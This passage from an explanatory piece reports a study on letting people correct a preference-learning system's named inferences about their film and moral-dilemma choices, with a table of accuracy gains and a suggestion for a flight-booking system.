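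Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 449 people choosing films and 450 judging moral dilemmas. Everyone made 20 choices. Some also saw three inferences with each choice. They could either keep or remove each inference, or move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the percentage-point change in the system's accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't used.

| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
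|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Also letting people change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

A standard statistical method that finds the main ways in which the options differ predicted film choices as well as the named dimensions did, and dilemma choices slightly worse. The large gains in the first row therefore don't come from the words as such. The advantage of the named dimensions is that people can read and correct them, but people had to check up to 60 inferences in addition to making 20 choices. The median session took about 10 minutes for films and 14 for dilemmas, including practice and a final evaluation.

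In every version of the test, people preferred the summaries that used their corrections, even in the films version, where they could only keep or remove inferences and their corrections didn't make the predictions more accurate. As with the choice between instructions and past choices, people's confidence in a description of their preferences was a poor guide to how well it predicted their choices.

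Corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and helped less as it had more. That suits a traveller who books a few flights a year. LISTEN-U could allow similar corrections without the ten dimensions, because its weights already belong to named attributes. It could turn the weights into a statement such as "you would pay about $35 to save an hour" and let the traveller change the number before it picks a flight.
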